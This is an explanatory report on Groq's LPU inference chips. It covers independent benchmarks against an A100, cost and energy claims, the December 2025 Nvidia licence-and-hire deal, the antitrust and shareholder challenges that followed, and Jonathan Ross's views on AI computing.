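The most detailed independent test of Groq's first chip comes from Usami and colleagues at San Francisco State University and two US national laboratories. They ran Llama 2 7B at two bytes per weight on a single A100 GPU and on GroqRack, Groq's 72-chip system. Prompts and answers were equally long, from 100 to 1,600 tokens. The GPU handled 1 to 32 requests at a time, while GroqRack handled only one.

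| Measurement | One A100 | GroqRack (72 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 100-token prompt | 16.8 ms | 252 ms |
| Prefill, 1,600-token prompt | 103.7 ms | 4,072 ms |
| Decode, time per token, one request | 11.88–13.64 ms | 2.98–3.05 ms |
| Decode, tokens per second, one request | 73–84 | 328–336 |
| Decode, tokens per second, 32 requests | 553–2,144 | Not tested |

*Results from Usami and colleagues.*

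GroqRack wrote each token about four times faster than the A100 but was up to 39 times slower at reading the prompt. The slow reading reflects the software more than the chip, since the program that Groq supplied processed the prompt one token at a time. GroqRack would still finish a 1,600-token prompt and answer in about 9 seconds, against 22 for the A100, because writing the answer takes most of the time.

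The GPU produced more total output than GroqRack once it handled more than four requests at a time. GroqRack couldn't use larger batches because it lacked the memory. Although the model was small, its weights and one full-length KV cache filled 14.6 of the 15.4 GiB across GroqRack's 72 chips, so a second full-length conversation wouldn't fit.

The test also suggests that memory is no longer Groq's bottleneck. At 80 TB/s, reading all the weights would take 0.17 ms even if only one chip worked at a time, but each token took 3 ms. Much of the remaining time is probably spent on communication between the chips and on the host processor, which has to select each token before the next pass can start.

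### Is it cheaper?

Groq's technology is almost certainly fast. Groq claims a speed of 300 tokens a second for Llama 2 70B, and Usami and colleagues measured a similar speed on a model a tenth of the size. NVIDIA reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second on the newer Groq 3 LPX, running Google's Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context.

Cost is much less certain. Groq's critics point to the number of chips an operator has to buy, house and power. Sharma lists 215 watts per chip, so 576 chips could draw up to 124 kW, while a B200 is rated at 1 kW. Such a system serves many users at once, so calculating its energy per token requires its total output as well as its power draw.

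Ross replied in July 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Groq CEO Jonathan Ross* (2025), that LPUs use about a third as much electricity per token as GPUs because they need no external memory, and that the hardware pays for itself in two to four years. The electricity claim has a good basis in physics, since Patel and Singh put the energy for fetching 64 bits from external memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for a calculation on the chip. But a GPU with a large batch spreads each fetch over many users, and electricity is only part of the cost of a token.

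Usami and colleagues measured neither energy nor cost. A rough estimate from rated power is that their 72 Groq chips, at 215 watts each and about 330 tokens a second in total, would use up to 47 joules per token, compared with about 5 for a 400-watt A100 handling a single request. Neither system would necessarily draw its full rated power, and a setup that keeps all the LPUs busy with many users would use far less energy per token. Ross's figure, which he gave while selling such a system, might hold for it.

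### From rival to partner

According to a July 2025 TBPN Digest headline, Ross said that LPUs beat GPUs on the economics of inference. In June 2026, six months after joining Nvidia, he told Turc that GPUs running very large batches offer the lowest cost per token. He said LPUs make economic sense mainly when users want fast answers, and that combining the two covers the range between lowest cost and fastest response.

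He was more direct at an Nvidia conference that March. In *Jonathan Ross on AI Chips* (2026), he says Groq had very fast AI but not enough throughput to deliver it to customers, and that it "couldn't run anything large". That last claim is an overstatement, since Groq had run a 70-billion-parameter model. Ross also had a conflict of interest, because his new employer sells GPUs. But the memory calculation and the GroqRack results support his main point.

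He proposes the following division of work:

- GPUs do all of the prefill, which is highly parallel.
- During decode, GPUs handle attention. It relies on the KV cache, which grows with every conversation and needs a lot of memory.
- LPUs handle the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights in a typical model. These weights are the same for every user and don't grow, so they suit a small, fast memory.

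The work has to pass back and forth between the chips at every layer, so a model with 40 layers needs about 40 round trips per token and a very fast link. Ross says both kinds of chip are busier this way than either would be alone. According to 张, he also suggests using GPUs alone for free users, the combination for paying professionals, and LPUs alone for the most demanding decode work.

Usami and colleagues modelled a simpler split, with prefill on an A100 and decode on GroqRack. Moving the KV cache over an ordinary 25-gigabit network adds 0.21 ms per prompt token. Their 1,600-token case would then take about 5.3 seconds, compared with 9 on GroqRack alone and 22 on the A100 alone. The split saves time unless the prompt is roughly 50 times longer than the answer. They didn't build the combined system, and they note that there is no standard way to move a KV cache between GPUs and other kinds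 of chip.

How much the combination is worth depends on what people will pay for speed. Ross expects demand from AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps and can try more ideas in the same time if each step is faster. He recalls an experiment at Groq in which Qwen 32B, a mid-sized open model, needed more attempts at a set of mathematical proofs than Anthropic's much stronger Opus but solved them all faster and more cheaply. But *The Inference Shift* (2026), from the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that speed won't matter for agents when no human is waiting for the answer.

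## What did the Nvidia deal do, and what has Ross done since?

On 24 December 2025 Groq and Nvidia announced that Nvidia would license Groq's inference technology and hire Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other staff. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still license the technology to others. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025), Groq would continue as an independent company, and its chief financial officer, Simon Edwards, would replace Ross as chief executive. Groq kept its cloud service, GroqCloud. Wccftech's *No, NVIDIA Isn’t Acquiring Groq, But Jensen Just Executed a ‘Surgical’ Masterclass* quotes an email in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told staff "we are not acquiring Groq as a company".

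This was a licence-and-hire deal, also known as a reverse acquihire, in which a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key people without buying the start-up. Microsoft and Meta had made several such deals in the previous three years. Nvidia had made one three months earlier with Enfabrica, a start-up whose technology connects AI chips to each other.

### Where the $20 billion figure comes from

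Neither company announced a price. Alex Davis, whose firm Disruptive had led Groq's last funding round, told CNBC it was $20 billion. A person involved in the deal gave The Information about the same number, but the publication could not tell whether it included later payments tied to the performance of the people Nvidia hired. The $20 billion figure was nearly three times investors' valuation of Groq that September.

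Nvidia's annual report gives a lower figure. Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion, including interest, within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The other $3 billion was probably restricted Nvidia stock for executives and employees. Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전*, a Korean report on a shareholder lawsuit filed in October 2026, says the plaintiffs attribute about $3 billion to that stock and about $17 billion to licence fees to Groq.

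| Payment | Amount | Recipient | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at closing | $13.0 billion | Groq | Nvidia's annual report |
| Due within a year | $4.0 billion | Groq | Nvidia's annual report |
| Restricted Nvidia stock | About $3 billion | Executives and employees | The plaintiffs' allegation |

*How the reported $20 billion seems to break down.*

Both totals can be right. Employees normally receive restricted stock over several years if they stay, so companies usually record it as pay and leave it out of a purchase price.

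The annual report also shows that Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion for Groq's technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the separate assets. Goodwill includes the value of a trained team and the gains a buyer expects from combining the new business with its own. About 85% of the recorded value was therefore for something other than the licensed technology. A balance sheet from Nvidia (2026) lists total goodwill of $20.8 billion that January, more than two thirds of it from the Groq deal.

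US accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it acquires a business. Huang's email can still be accurate, because a team and its technology can count as a business under those rules even if the legal company stays with its old owners. But the goodwill entry makes it harder to describe the deal as an ordinary licence.

### Ross's account of how it began

Ross says the deal began as an attempt to buy Nvidia's chips. Groq asked for about 100,000 GPUs, presumably to run alongside its own LPUs, and Nvidia's money arrived three weeks after the first call.

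He is the only source for this, and the order was very large for Groq. Huang had said in 2024 that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs would cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, about twice what Groq had raised in its main funding rounds. The request may well have started the conversation, but Groq would have needed a partner, a loan or a long payment schedule to buy the chips.

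The three weeks matter more than the GPUs, because an ordinary acquisition of this size would almost certainly have taken longer.

### Why the form of the deal matters

Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, companies must report large acquisitions of shares or assets to the US antitrust agencies before closing, then normally wait 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information. An exclusive licence can count as buying an asset, because the seller gives up the right to use it. A non-exclusive licence usually doesn't, and neither does hiring people. Nvidia could therefore pay Groq without the wait, provided the deal was what its paperwork described.

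The agencies can still act later, because the Clayton Act bans acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition, whether or not the companies had to report them. But Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains why a case would be hard to prove. Antitrust cases generally depend on whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. The government would have to show that the licence and the hiring together worked as a merger.

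The form of the deal also affects shareholders. In Delaware, where most US start-ups are incorporated, a merger normally needs shareholders' approval, and those who object can often ask a court to set a fair price for their shares. Selling all or nearly all of a company's assets also needs a vote, but a licence doesn't unless a court decides it amounted to such a sale.

### The senators' case against the deal

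Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued in a letter to Huang dated 19 March 2026 that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name" (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They cited a federal rule under which agencies must ignore any device used to avoid reporting a deal and judge the deal by its substance.

Their main economic argument is that the nominally non-exclusive licence is exclusive in practice. Another chipmaker could license Groq's designs, but most of the people able to improve them would be working for Nvidia, so the designs would gradually fall behind. Nvidia recorded far more goodwill than technology in its accounts, which fits this argument well.

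According to the letter, Groq may also have lost OpenAI as a customer. The two companies had reportedly been discussing chips for some kinds of inference, and the talks ended after the Nvidia deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. This is the letter's best evidence of harm to competition, though OpenAI's talks with Groq might have failed anyway.

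Other parts of the case are weaker. The senators repeat a press description of Nvidia getting "all of Groq's assets", but Groq kept its cloud business and the right to license its technology. Their claim that LPUs were cheaper to run than GPUs comes from Groq and one of its investors, and independent tests have not established it. Groq was also a small seller that had raised money on forecasts of large contracts, while Nvidia's revenue for the year was $216 billion. The deal therefore mostly removed competition that Groq might have offered later.

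The senators asked whether Nvidia had chosen the deal's structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, what share of Groq's workforce it would hire, who would own the LPU designs and whether other companies could still license them. They wanted answers by 3 April, but Nvidia does not appear to have published any.

### The Justice Department's inquiry

The New York Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 9 September 2026 that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny (Reuters, *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*, 2026). The department had opened the inquiry shortly after the December announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information.

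Senator Warren and colleagues urged the agencies in February to investigate, according to a press release from her office (2026). If the inquiry began as early as the newspaper reports, the senators probably didn't prompt it.

Nvidia's spokesperson called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed" and said it rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers. Stanciuc notes that the spokesperson defended the deal's result without answering the question about its structure.

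The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. The fine would probably be for failing to report an acquisition, for which the 2025 maximum was $53,088 a day. A full year of fines would come to about $19 million, or roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia paid Groq, which would do little to discourage similar deals.

The deal would be difficult to undo because a court can cancel a licence but can't make engineers return to their old employer or forget what they have built since. In *Nvidia's Quasi-Merger With Groq Raises Unique Remedy Concerns*, Kazimirov compares the deal to earlier ones by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and argues that a remedy he had proposed for language-model companies would not work for a chipmaker.

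### The shareholders' lawsuit

Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, former Groq engineers who held shares in the company, sued in Delaware on 2 October 2026. They allege that Groq's board gave the company's technology and workforce to Nvidia without a shareholder vote and without properly trying to get the best price. According to Kwon, they say ordinary shareholders lost billions of dollars and were left with what was in effect an empty shell.

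Part of the alleged loss is tax. When a buyer buys shareholders' shares, the company usually owes no tax on the sale, but a licence fee is income for the company, which pays tax on it before shareholders receive anything. At the federal rate of 21%, the tax on $17 billion would be about $3.6 billion, although Groq's past losses and other deductions would reduce it.

The plaintiffs' other complaint is that the $3 billion in Nvidia stock was part of the price for Groq but went to selected executives and employees. Nvidia could answer that it was paying people to join the company, which is what restricted stock is normally for. The dispute matters because Delaware courts usually defer to a board's business judgement but examine a deal much more closely if the people who approved it had a personal interest in it.

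Ross's own account could help the plaintiffs, because if only three weeks passed between the first call and the payment, the board had little time to look for another bidder or have the business valued. Groq's best defence is the price, which was far above what professional investors had paid three months earlier. Groq says that the suit has no merit and that the deal brought considerable value to the company, its investors and its employees.

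Public reports don't establish whether Ross is a defendant. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* says the suit is against Groq's directors and "a former officer", unnamed in its summary, who could be Ross or Madra. Kwon lists Nvidia among the defendants, but Law360 does not. Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, also describes a suit against the board. Law360 specialises in court cases, so its account is probably more reliable. There appear to be no public reports of later filings or a ruling.

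### Ross at Nvidia, and Groq without him

Ross became Nvidia's chief software architect. The title suits him, since Groq's chip depends heavily on its compiler. He now works for a former competitor whose CUDA software, which most AI developers already use, is one of the main reasons customers found it hard to switch to chips like Groq's.

Nvidia presented the deal's first product, the Groq 3 LPX, on 16 March 2026, 82 days after the announcement. The LPX is a rack of LPUs that works alongside the GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, and it went into production in August. Even the first TPU took 15 months, so Groq must have done much of the work on the new chip before Nvidia paid for it. Huang had told staff in December that Nvidia would add Groq's processors to its existing systems for customers who need quick responses, and the LPX does that.

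About 150 to 200 engineers moved to Nvidia with Ross, according to Kwon. Groq kept its name and its cloud, and in 2026 it raised $650 million to expand that cloud. Nvidia had paid Groq $13 billion only months earlier, but most of that payment had presumably gone to shareholders and taxes.

Downing reports that Groq now plans to install Groq 3 LPX racks, so it would be buying from Nvidia a machine based on Groq's own technology. This supports the senators' prediction about who would develop the LPU after the deal, though it doesn't prove that the deal was a merger. Groq can still compete with other cloud companies, including ones that rent out Nvidia's GPUs, but it would depend on Nvidia for new hardware.

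### What Ross says about AI and computing

Ross's most consistent public argument is that cheaper computing raises total demand for it. Economists call a strong version of this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If the price of a token halves, total spending rises only if people use more than twice as many tokens. Tripling their use would raise spending by 50%, while increasing it by 60% would lower spending by 20%.

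The strongest objection is that the first outcome isn't guaranteed. Recent figures support Ross's view: Nvidia reported a 73% rise in quarterly revenue and said in the same announcement that some companies had cut their inference costs by up to ten times. But much of the spending on AI hardware is based on expected future use, so it doesn't yet show that people will pay for all those tokens.

He also expects AI agents to multiply demand, because an agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task. This is plausible, but customers pay for finished work, and competition gives developers a reason to make agents that use fewer tokens or smaller models.

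Both predictions would benefit Ross's employer, as they benefited Groq before. He has had a financial reason to make them for about a decade, though that doesn't make them wrong.

Ross has called "complacency" technology's biggest threat to society. It is unclear from that word alone whether he worries more about people adopting AI too slowly or about their ignoring its dangers, and these concerns call for nearly opposite policies. A critic could also reply that some of the most serious risks come from companies that are not complacent and release powerful systems too quickly because they fear losing a race.

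He has said far less about the risk that people will misuse AI or lose control of it. He also appears not to have set out a detailed position on US export controls for chips, though he now holds a senior post at Nvidia, the company those controls affect most.
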